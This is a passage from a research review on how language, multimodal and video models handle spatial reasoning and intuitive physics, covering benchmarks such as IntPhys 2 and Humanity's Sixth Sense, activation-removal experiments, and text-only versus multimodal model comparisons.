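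MentalGrid's random movements make guessing harder, because they can put the chair far from the desk. Knowing how rooms usually look should help much less with questions about later states than with questions about the unchanged room. Some of the models' drop in accuracy after the movements may therefore come from losing this help, not from poor simulation.

Floor plans are easier to guess. An apartment might have a hall that opens onto five rooms, and one more door between the kitchen and the living room. A plan that only connects the hall to every other room would get five of the six connections right, or 0.83 on the overlap measure, even if the model ignored the doors in the photographs. Blueprint-Bench 2 gives a random plan a score of zero, but a random plan is much worse than this guess. The models it tests also keep a notepad from one apartment to the next, and Andon Labs says the best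 ones use it to record what typical apartments are like.

People use such knowledge too. It probably doesn't explain most of the recent improvement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro must also have known that halls lead to kitchens. But a better baseline would be a model given the list of rooms but no photographs. The difference between its score and Gemini 4 Carbon's would show how much the newer model gains from the photographs.

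### Better perception, simulation or code

Better perception alone could account for much of the improvement on floor plans and furniture. A model has to combine many views of an apartment, or compare a shelf with a diagram drawn from another angle, but nothing moves, so it doesn't have to predict what happens next. Models from 2025 could already solve Rush Hour from coordinates, and GPT-5.2 could pick out the odd cube stack once the stacks were lined up. If newer models extract more accurate positions from pictures, their scores should rise sharply even if they are no better at simulation.

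There is also evidence that newer models have become good at building symbolic simulators. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra handles turn-based games whose rules and goals it has to discover. The model wrote the rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for recording the state and planning its actions. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. The rules and the recorded state together form a world model that it uses to plan ahead, though no part of this world model needs to resemble a picture.

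A model that can read the coordinates of a cube stack from a picture can also write a short program to rotate it by any angle without error. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models practise each task five times with a simulated robot, then attempt it in new rooms, keeping only the notes and code they wrote. Success may depend as much on a good program as on anything in the model's activations. But tools don't help a model that uses them badly. When Zeller and colleagues gave a model tools for Rush Hour, it mostly cropped and resized the pictures, and its accuracy did not improve.

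Repeating the cube-stack test with a current model would help separate these explanations. Researchers could present the same stacks as pictures and as coordinates, with and without letting the model run code. If newer models beat older ones only on the pictures, their perception has improved. If they also do better with coordinates and no code, they have improved at the transformation itself. Varying the angle, as with the letter figures, would also show whether they turn the stack gradually.

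## Intuitive physics in language, multimodal and video models

Without using formulas, people predict how everyday objects will fall, roll, collide and disappear behind one another. Psychologists call this ability *intuitive physics*. It includes the expectations that an object falls if nothing holds it up (support), that solid things don't pass through each other (solidity), that hidden things continue to exist (permanence), and that a moving ball pushes what it hits (collision).

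*Textbook physics* consists of named quantities and equations. A model could be good at it and still lack intuitive physics. It might correctly calculate a ball's speed at the bottom of a ramp, but rate as plausible a video of a ball that rolls up a ramp without slowing down.

Models can learn textbook physics from textbooks, but researchers disagree about how they could acquire intuitive physics. Video or descriptions of everyday events might be enough, or models might need something that neither provides, such as handling objects or starting with the right structure.

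### Everyday physics in words

A model can answer many simple questions about everyday physics by word association. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives the example of a dropped glass, which is more likely to break on tile than on carpet. A person might imagine the impact, but a model could get this right because words about broken glass appear more often near "tile" than near "carpet" in text.

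Pairs of descriptions with opposite outcomes make this kind of shortcut easier to detect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses seven sets of questions built from such pairs, for example about whether an object floats or sinks. Every prompt included two solved examples because accuracy was too low without them. The models may have been weak at physics, or they may only have needed examples of the kind of answer expected.

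Reviews of earlier tests are mostly pessimistic. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) concludes that strong verbal reasoning generally doesn't lead to reliable physical prediction. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes models' failures to a lack of perceptual experience. But the failures alone don't establish their cause, and many of the models tested are now old.

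Altered physics is a stricter test, because a model that relies on what it has read about the real world will get the wrong answer. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 14 simulated rooms that each break one law of ordinary physics, and one room that breaks none. The model receives the positions and movements of balls and boxes as structured readings, so it doesn't have to interpret pictures. It can push, throw or hold objects and build simple instruments. Nobody tells it that anything is unusual. After at most 100 turns, it writes a report, and another language model checks whether the report states the hidden law correctly and whether the recorded experiments support it.

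In one room, a force drives a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for ten units of time. While holding a blue ball, GPT-6 Astra noticed the red ball start moving. It postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would also reset the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a similar restart but carried on with its original plan.

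In another room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour whenever they collided. Either the balls were exchanging colours, or each was flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra tested the two explanations by making two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

GPT-6 Astra discovered the hidden law in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the room, it succeeded in 12 of 42. The other models' zero scores exaggerate its lead, because Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 7 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-6 Astra, but none of Claude's reports passed the check on evidence. In the ordinary room, 13 of the models' 36 reports claimed a strange law or gave an unsupported explanation. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball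 travelled further on it, but the ball was already moving before the push.

These results show that a language model can sometimes work out unfamiliar physics from measurements alone. They are weak evidence about everyday physical judgement, because discovering a law without hints is much harder than predicting that a glass will break.

### Measuring surprise

Infants can't answer questions about physics, so developmental psychologists use the *violation-of-expectation* method, which compares how long infants look at a possible event and an impossible one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen comes down the ball is either there or gone. If infants look longer when the ball is gone, the researchers infer that they expected it to be there.

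For a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time:

1. The researchers divide the video into short overlapping windows, typically of 16 to 32 frames.
2. The model receives the first part of each window and predicts the rest. Some models predict pixels. LeCun's JEPA models predict the lists of numbers that an encoder computes from the frames.
3. The researchers measure the difference between the prediction and what actually follows, and average it over the video. Call this average *E*.
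4. They compare two videos that are identical except for the violation: *S* = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible).

A positive *S* counts as a correct answer, so guessing gets half the pairs right. The subtraction is necessary because a busy scene is harder to predict than an empty one, whether or not anything impossible happens. Most multimodal language models don't predict video, so researchers ask them directly whether the events are plausible.

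*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on 1,416 realistic simulated videos. The videos test permanence, solidity, continuity (objects don't jump from place to place) and immutability (objects keep their shape). In every video, something hides an object for a while, or the camera turns away from it.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way. The ball should change course if the brick is there and roll straight on if it isn't. The other two videos show the impossible outcomes, where the ball rolls straight on despite the brick or swerves without one. A model therefore can't succeed just by treating swerves as impossible.

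The table compares the results with those on the original IntPhys, which has simpler scenes. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are JEPA models trained on video.

| | IntPhys 2, main set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 98.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 53.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | – |
| Cosmos-4B (video prediction) | 49.4% | 85.4% |

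The models' scores are even weaker than they look, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Guessing on all 506 pairs a dozen times would give a best score of about 53.6% on average. The people also had some advantages, since they watched ten physically possible videos first and their score combines the votes of three viewers, but this can't account for a gap of almost 40 points. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

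### From the vision encoder to the language model

A multimodal model usually consists of a vision encoder, a language model, and a projection layer that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tried to find out where physical information gets lost in such models. They tested models on GRASP, a set of simple simulated videos. People score about 80% on it, but none of the models exceeded 54%.

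The models could recognise the objects well enough. With the best method of reading out its answers, the largest Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 99.7% of questions about colour, shape and movement. Ballout and colleagues then trained two-layer probes on activations from different stages of the models to tell plausible videos from implausible ones. The best probe on vision encoder activations reached 85%. In all nine open models, probes did worse on activations from the end of the language model. They conclude that the vision encoder captures the necessary information but the language model fails to use it.

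This probably overstates what the encoder learned about physics. The researchers averaged its activations over the whole video, which removes most of the information about the order of events. They also trained and tested the probes on the same 16 scenes. In a scene where a dropped ball either lands or stops in mid-air, a probe only has to learn that a ball high in the picture means "implausible". The encoder would then have recorded only where the ball was, and the probe would have learned in training which positions were implausible.

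On IntPhys 2, every probe performed at chance, including those on the vision encoder. So poor transfer of information from the encoder to the rest of the model may explain failures on simple videos, but it can't be the main problem when the encoder hasn't captured the relevant events. Some events may also have been lost because the models received only one frame per second, and a ball can easily pass through a wall between two frames.

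### Collisions under different laws

*InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested whether multimodal models can learn new physical laws from a few videos. The model may first see example videos that follow the same laws as the test scene. It then sees the first frame of the simulated test scene and answers a multiple-choice question about a collision described in words.

In the ordinary world, when a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass head-on in a perfectly elastic collision, the first object stops and the second moves off at the first one's original speed. In one altered world, the moving object continues at its original speed. In another, red objects pass through everything and other objects behave normally. A model that had learned from the examples should do equally well in ordinary and altered worlds.

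The 13 or more models had trouble even with ordinary collisions. Examples helped when they agreed with real physics but did little when they contradicted it. The models relied heavily on the wording of the examples and often ignored the videos. We would expect this from a model that has learned sentences about collisions but doesn't connect them to the videos.

GPT-6 Astra's discoveries in the simulated rooms show that models can sometimes abandon ordinary physics. However, it is a newer model that received exact positions and could run its own experiments. The difference might come from better reasoning or from not having to extract the motion from video.

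### What models learn from watching

V-JEPA's score of 98.3% on the original IntPhys is the best evidence that video can supply what text lacks. Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) that V-JEPA acquired its physical expectations by predicting video, without being taught any laws or told which events were impossible. As Ballout and colleagues note, the same study found that models like V-JEPA did much better than multimodal language models on three sets of videos. VideoMAEv2 learned from video by predicting pixels and scored only 59.4%, which fits LeCun's view that pixel prediction is the wrong task.

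The drop to 53.8% on IntPhys 2 shows that these expectations are fragile, possibly because of limited memory. A model whose window covers two seconds can't detect that a ball is missing after three seconds behind a wall. Researchers can stretch the window by using fewer frames per second, but this makes the motion jerky. Memory is probably not the whole explanation, though, since models did best on permanence, where the main task is remembering a hidden object.

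Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* whether the kind of training video was the problem. Because infants learn from their own surroundings, not from internet clips, the researchers trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, recordings from cameras worn by three young children, and compared it with three other models on IntPhys 2.

| Model | Training video | Score |
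|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1.73 million hours, mostly not from a first-person view | 52% |
| VideoMAE | 472 hours from children's cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements. They may be right, but the experiment is poor evidence for this because every model scored close to chance, so the test was too hard to show which kind of data is better. The recordings also cover only a small part of childhood. SAYCam contains fewer than 200 hours from each child, while a child of two and a half who is awake for 11 hours a day has had about 10,000 hours of experience.

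*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports that a model called BabyZWM learned about support, cohesion and the transfer of force from another collection of head-camera videos. This result is more favourable, but the test was easier because the model didn't have to remember hidden objects, as IntPhys 2 requires. Children's everyday views therefore seem to contain enough information to learn some intuitive physics, at least with a suitable training method.

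### Surprise in the wrong place

A model can also get a pair of videos right for the wrong reason. Its average error might be higher for the impossible video because of a flickering shadow in the corner, and the usual score would still count this as a success. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) therefore marked when and where each violation becomes visible, and calculated a second score from the errors in that region alone.

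In one example, a V-JEPA model had a correct local score of 0.069 but an overall score of −0.017, because errors elsewhere in the picture outweighed its response to the violation. In another, the overall score was barely positive but the local score was −0.032, so the model was marked correct even though the violation had not increased its surprise.

Early in training on children's head-camera videos, the two scores gave different answers for 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). By the end of training, they disagreed on about 11%. The early figure deserves less weight because the model got fewer than half of the pairs right by either score, and two independent random guesses would disagree half the time.

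On the principle of continuity, the model that Su and colleagues trained on SAYCam scored about 80% overall but 54% locally, so most of its apparent success came from parts of the video outside the event being tested. A larger V-JEPA model trained on about two million internet videos scored 68% overall and 73% locally, which suggests that training on more video can produce expectations about the event itself.

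Local scores can also mislead. In one pair from the original IntPhys, three of the four models made larger errors in the marked region when the event was *possible*. Xu and Cai suspect this happened because the possible video had a moving object in that region and the impossible one did not. A moving object is harder to predict than an empty background, even when the model's prediction includes the object.

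A model may not need to train on video to score slightly above chance on IntPhys 2. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) used four encoders trained only on still images. The researchers measured how smoothly each encoder's activations changed from frame to frame and chose the less smooth video as the impossible one. Each encoder scored between 58.8% and 61.7%, a little better than V-JEPA 2. The researchers don't claim that the encoders understand physics. Their method also can't tell when a film of a shattering glass is running backwards, because it looks equally smooth in both directions.

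The paper also reports 93.3% from combining the four encoders, and says that the combination follows the most confident one. This figure needs caution because it is suspiciously close to 93.75%, the share of pairs on which at least one of four independent random guesses would be right.

### Adding a simulator

Another approach is to turn the video into a simulation, much as Tenenbaum's group did with verbal descriptions. *PhysMind* (2026) reconstructs the objects and their motion, then changes the scene and reruns the simulation. On CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, it answered 72.6% of questions correctly, compared with about 67% for GPT-5.5.

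The two systems' totals were close, but PhysMind was 19 points ahead on questions about what would have happened if, for example, one object had been absent, and GPT-5.5 was 19 points ahead on questions about what would happen next. A model can often predict what happens next by continuing a motion already in the video. Removing an object might lead to collisions that the video doesn't contain, which a simulator can compute. On Physion++, where the task is to predict whether objects will touch, both systems scored only 58% to 60%.

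### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Newer models still do far worse than people at interpreting ordinary photographs and videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 tasks that most adults find easy. The best, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right, compared with 93.1% for people. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark now lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

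The tasks have written answers, and an answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a list. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a post by Elorian, which helped develop the test, includes a question about whether two more books would fit on a shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but three leading models answered no on every attempt. Another question is whether the chains on a horse-drawn plough are carrying its weight. The chains are taut, but the same models described them as slack.

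The test also includes social questions, such as who is in charge in a scene, but the gap remains without them. On physical and spatial tasks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 94.9%. On social tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1% and people scored 89.1%. The next table breaks down the physical and spatial tasks further.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Infer what is hidden | 60% | 40% |
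| Judge what fits or would work | 56% | 56% |
| Take another viewpoint | 44% | 40% |
| Judge what is within reach | 22% | 59% |

Judging by the percentages, the last row probably covers only 27 tasks, so its exact scores are uncertain. Still, the two models evidently have different weaknesses. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell to 6.6%, so neither model could succeed by guessing from the question.

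The gap between models and people may be somewhat exaggerated. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if all the reviewers agreed on the answer, which removed questions that people find difficult or ambiguous. The grading can also be harsh. When asked where a traveller in a painting had entered the frame, the three models answered "the lower-left side", but the correct answer was the bottom edge.

Much of the difficulty is in perception. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something implied, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. In tasks about whether something fits, most errors came from misjudging size. Letting models use tools to crop and enlarge the pictures raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% on a subset of tasks. Across the four systems tested this way, failures fell from 944 to 759. But depth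 errors, such as mistaking overlap in the picture for two things being next to each other, fell only from 102 to 101. People judge depth from the same flat pictures, presumably using what they already know, such as the usual size of a car.

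## How training on images changes reasoning about text

Most leading models learned from images as well as text, so their scores don't show how much a model can learn from text alone. Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative. Developers often build a multimodal model by attaching a vision encoder to a finished text-only model and training the combination to answer questions about images. Researchers can then give both versions the same questions in words, without pictures, so any difference in their answers must come from the extra training. That training can include new text as well as images, so the difference may not be due to images alone. Researchers also need access to both versions, which limits the comparison to open models.

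### Removing the difference between text and images

For *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, researchers edited the activations of ten multimodal models while the models answered questions in words. They first averaged a model's activations for text, **t**, and for images, **p**. The direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1, is

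**v** = (**t** − **p**) / ‖**t** − **p**‖.

While the model reads a question, the researchers replace its activations **h** with

**h** − α(**h** · **v**)**v**.

With α = 1, this removes everything that lies along **v** and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) for text and (1, 1) for images. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so **v** = (0.6, 0.8). For a word with activations (2, 1), **h** · **v** is 2, and full removal leaves (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A word with activations (5, 5) ends up at the same point, because it differed from the first word only along **v**. If that difference encoded which way a walker was facing, later layers could no longer use that information.

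The researchers had to calculate this direction differently across models. For Chameleon-7B, they averaged the lists of numbers that represent text tokens and image tokens before any processing. For the Qwen3-VL models, they calculated a separate direction at each layer. The sizes of the effects therefore can't be compared across model designs. The method can also miss an effect. In Chameleon-30B, several versions of the direction had no effect, but one calculated from real photographs lowered the score on navigation questions by 33.6 points.

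### Navigation, rotation and colour

The navigation questions, which are much like the walker's puzzle, describe a series of steps and turns and ask whether the walker ends up back at the start. When the researchers removed the direction at one early layer of Chameleon-7B, accuracy on these questions fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had such a selective effect, nor did any of 20 others adjusted to remove as much of the activations as the real direction.

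Chameleon-7B was bad at both tasks even before the edit, which makes this result less impressive. Its navigation score fell from 42% to about 14% after the edit. Guessing would get about half right, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its logic scores were also at or below chance, so they aren't evidence that its logic survived the edit. In another run, the same edit lowered the navigation score by only 13.2 points.

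The Qwen3-VL models provide better evidence because they could do more of the tasks. The table shows their accuracy before and after the removal. Random guessing would score 25% on every task except the logic puzzles, where it would score 50%.

| Questions in words | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation, easy | 32% → 19% | 78% → 23% |
| Paper folding, easy | 79% → 31% | 89% → 50% |
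| Taking another viewpoint, easy | 59% → 27% | 54% → 32% |
| Taking another viewpoint, hard | 69% → 26% | 62% → 36% |
| Recalling colours and materials | 100% → 96% | 100% → 29% |
| Logic puzzles about who is lying | 44% → 45% | 58% → 56% |

On mental rotation, the real direction lowered the larger model's score by 55 points, compared with an average of 7 for five random directions. But the real direction also lowered the share of answers the model finished, from 77% to 40%. On paper folding, accuracy and the share of finished answers both fell from 89% to 50%, so unfinished answers could explain the whole drop. They don't explain the drop on the viewpoint questions, where both models still finished nearly all their answers but got many more wrong. Random directions changed those scores by at most 4 points.

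The logic puzzles are again a poor control, since both models were close to guessing. The larger model was good at true-or-false expressions, and its accuracy on them fell from 88% to 77%, much less than on most of the spatial tasks.

The direction also carries non-spatial information. Removing it badly damaged the larger model's memory for colours and materials, even in descriptions with no spatial relations. The smaller model kept that ability but had trouble tracking objects repainted many times. Removing the direction hardly affected navigation in Qwen3-VL-8B, but in the 32B model it lowered the navigation score in one test and raised it by 39 points in another.

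The researchers call the affected representations "vision-shaped" but don't specify their format. The results show that the models need something along this direction to answer certain questions about text, but not that they form anything like a picture.

### What the text-only models already had

A multimodal model might depend on this direction because of its image training, or because its text-only predecessor already depended on it. To find out which, the researchers identified directions in multimodal models and removed the same directions from text-only models.

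Removing Chameleon-7B's direction lowered the navigation score by 27.2 points in Chameleon-7B but by only 2.0 points in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model. The researchers conclude that multimodal training introduced the structure in Chameleon.

However, Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch on text and images together, using a design similar to LLaMA's but not LLaMA-7B's weights. There is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to use the same direction for the same purpose, so Chameleon's direction may be little better than a random one in LLaMA-7B. The researchers themselves warn that transfers to unrelated text models find nothing "by default", although they treat LLaMA-7B as a matched model. The small drop is therefore weak evidence about what image training added.

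The Qwen comparison is more reliable because Qwen2.5-VL was built from Qwen2.5, which makes a direction more likely to represent the same thing in both models. Removing the multimodal model's direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered scores on spatial questions by 18.5 points more than scores on logic questions. In the text-only Qwen3-8B, the difference was about 34 points, compared with 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B itself.

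The text-only Qwen models must therefore already have been using something along this direction. This is good evidence that training on text alone can produce part of the structure that multimodal models use for spatial questions, at least in Qwen2.5, which was originally trained only on text. Less is public about Qwen3's training data.

The researchers conclude that image training strengthened this structure and made it more specialised. The evidence is better for specialisation than for strengthening. In the text-only Qwen3-8B, the removal also lowered scores by about 5 points on every kind of task, which didn't happen in the multimodal version. But the gap between spatial and logic questions was no larger after image training.

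Training otherwise similar models from scratch with and without images is a cleaner test of whether images add something new. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) does this with small models on artificial tasks that require linking items to their properties. Models trained with meaningful images still did well on sequences longer than those in training. Text-only models did much worse on long sequences, and so did models given random noise in place of images, which shows that extra input alone wasn't enough. It is still unclear how far this applies to large models trained on ordinary text.

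### Readable but not used

The removal experiments also show that probes can mislead. BAGEL, one of the ten models, has separate routes for interpreting and generating images, which share a language model. A probe limited to the text–image direction from the interpreting route distinguished navigation questions from logic expressions about 73% of the time, yet removing that direction did not selectively harm performance on spatial questions. Removing the direction from the generating route did have a selective effect, but it also lowered BAGEL's score on a set of school maths problems by 53.6 points.

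Qwen3-VL-8B shows the reverse. At the layer where removal had the greatest effect, the important direction distinguished navigation questions from logic expressions only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Random directions can separate the two kinds of question because they use different words, and that difference is detectable almost everywhere in the activations.

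The researchers avoided this problem by probing only navigation questions. In the model Emu3, a probe correctly identified whether the walker ended up ahead of or behind the start 90% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Emu3 answered only 12% to 18% of the same questions correctly. The researchers infer that Emu3 had the information but could not use it. However, the probe worked best at the very start of the network, before much processing, so it may have been detecting how often words like "forward" appeared rather than a position Emu3 had computed.

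### Whether image training improves the answers

A model trained on images can come to depend on a representation without getting better at the task. Removing that representation can lower the model's score even if a version trained without images does just as well. Removal experiments therefore can't show whether image training helps. To find out, researchers have to compare the two versions' scores.

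*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes someone turning on the spot and seeing a different object in each direction. If you see a lamp, turn right and see a chair, then turn back to the left, you should see the lamp. People got every question right.

In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,892 questions about scenes described in words, covering tasks such as navigation, robot movements and object positions. Guessing would score about 27%. The table compares text-only models with their multimodal counterparts on both tests.

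| Test | Models | Reasoning first | Text-only | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on the spot | Qwen2.5, 7B | no | 41.9% | 48.7% |
| Turning on the spot | Qwen2.5, 32B | no | 72.8% | 59.8% |
| Turning on the spot | Qwen3, 8B | no | 41.0% | 59.2% |
| Turning on the spot | Qwen3, 4B | yes | 44.8% | 43.1% |
| Turning on the spot | Qwen3, 32B | yes | 58.0% | 96.6% |
| Scenes in words | Qwen2.5, 72B | no | 42.6% | 45.5% |
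| Scenes in words | Qwen3, 8B | no | 37.9% | 42.1% |
| Scenes in words | Qwen3, 8B | yes | 45.0% | 45.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the multimodal versions are consistently better, but the multimodal version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 13 points lower than the text-only one. The largest gain, for Qwen3-32B, may partly reflect the study's 1,024-token limit on reasoning rather than better spatial ability. With reasoning, the text-only model scored 81% after two turns but only 39% after five, which is worse than its 56% without reasoning, possibly because it ran out of tokens.

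The paper also reports that multimodal models represent the current heading more clearly. But the probe results it presents compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LLaMA2-7B, an older model from a different family, so the difference could have many causes other than training on images.

Guo and colleagues found smaller, more regular gains. Image training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 4.2 points, while letting the text-only version reason before answering raised it by 7.1. When both versions could reason, image training added only 0.6 points. On mental rotation, both versions scored between 24% and 28%, about the same as guessing. Qwen 3 VL's lead over Qwen 3 on the imagined letter figures was not significant.

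Some of these gains may not be spatial. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares seven text-only models with their matched multimodal versions on text questions about which categories include which others. Some of the multimodal versions did better on these too, apparently because they made better use of knowledge they already had.

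### Counting shapes from coordinates

In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) report the clearest case of image training failing to help. They gave models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums, and asked them to count the shapes of each kind. The code lists all the lines in random order, each written as the coordinates of its ends. Counting is much easier from the finished picture. From the code alone, a model has to find the four lines that make up each shape and then work out their angles.

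The multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, did well when they saw the picture. With only the code, they did far worse, and no better than the text-only models they came from. Written reasoning helped the models count all the shapes, which only requires following lines from one end to the next, but it didn't help them tell rectangles from trapeziums, which requires measuring. The same contrast between relations and distances appeared in other tests posed in words.

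Singh and colleagues also tried to match the models' activations for each piece of code to a separate vision encoder's activations for the picture the code produces. Matching worked much better than with an untrained network, but training on images generally made no difference. The text-only models had therefore already learned some structure that corresponds to pictures, as the Qwen removal experiments also suggest.

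They then tried a different kind of training on a small multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

1. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the picture.
2. Another copy, the student, sees only the code.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its activations just before the answer match the teacher's at every layer.

Neither copy received any indication that the task would be to count shapes. The student still became much better at counting them from code, even with up to eight shapes, though it had trained on at most four. The gains were smaller when the prompt included solved examples. General language ability fell slightly, from 72.5% to 70.1% on a broad test of knowledge.

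A model can learn to use what it knows about pictures when it reads text, but the usual training on questions about images doesn't reliably teach this. Singh and colleagues tested the student model only on the kind of drawing it was trained on, so it may have learned a method that works for these shapes but not for a floor plan or a falling mug.
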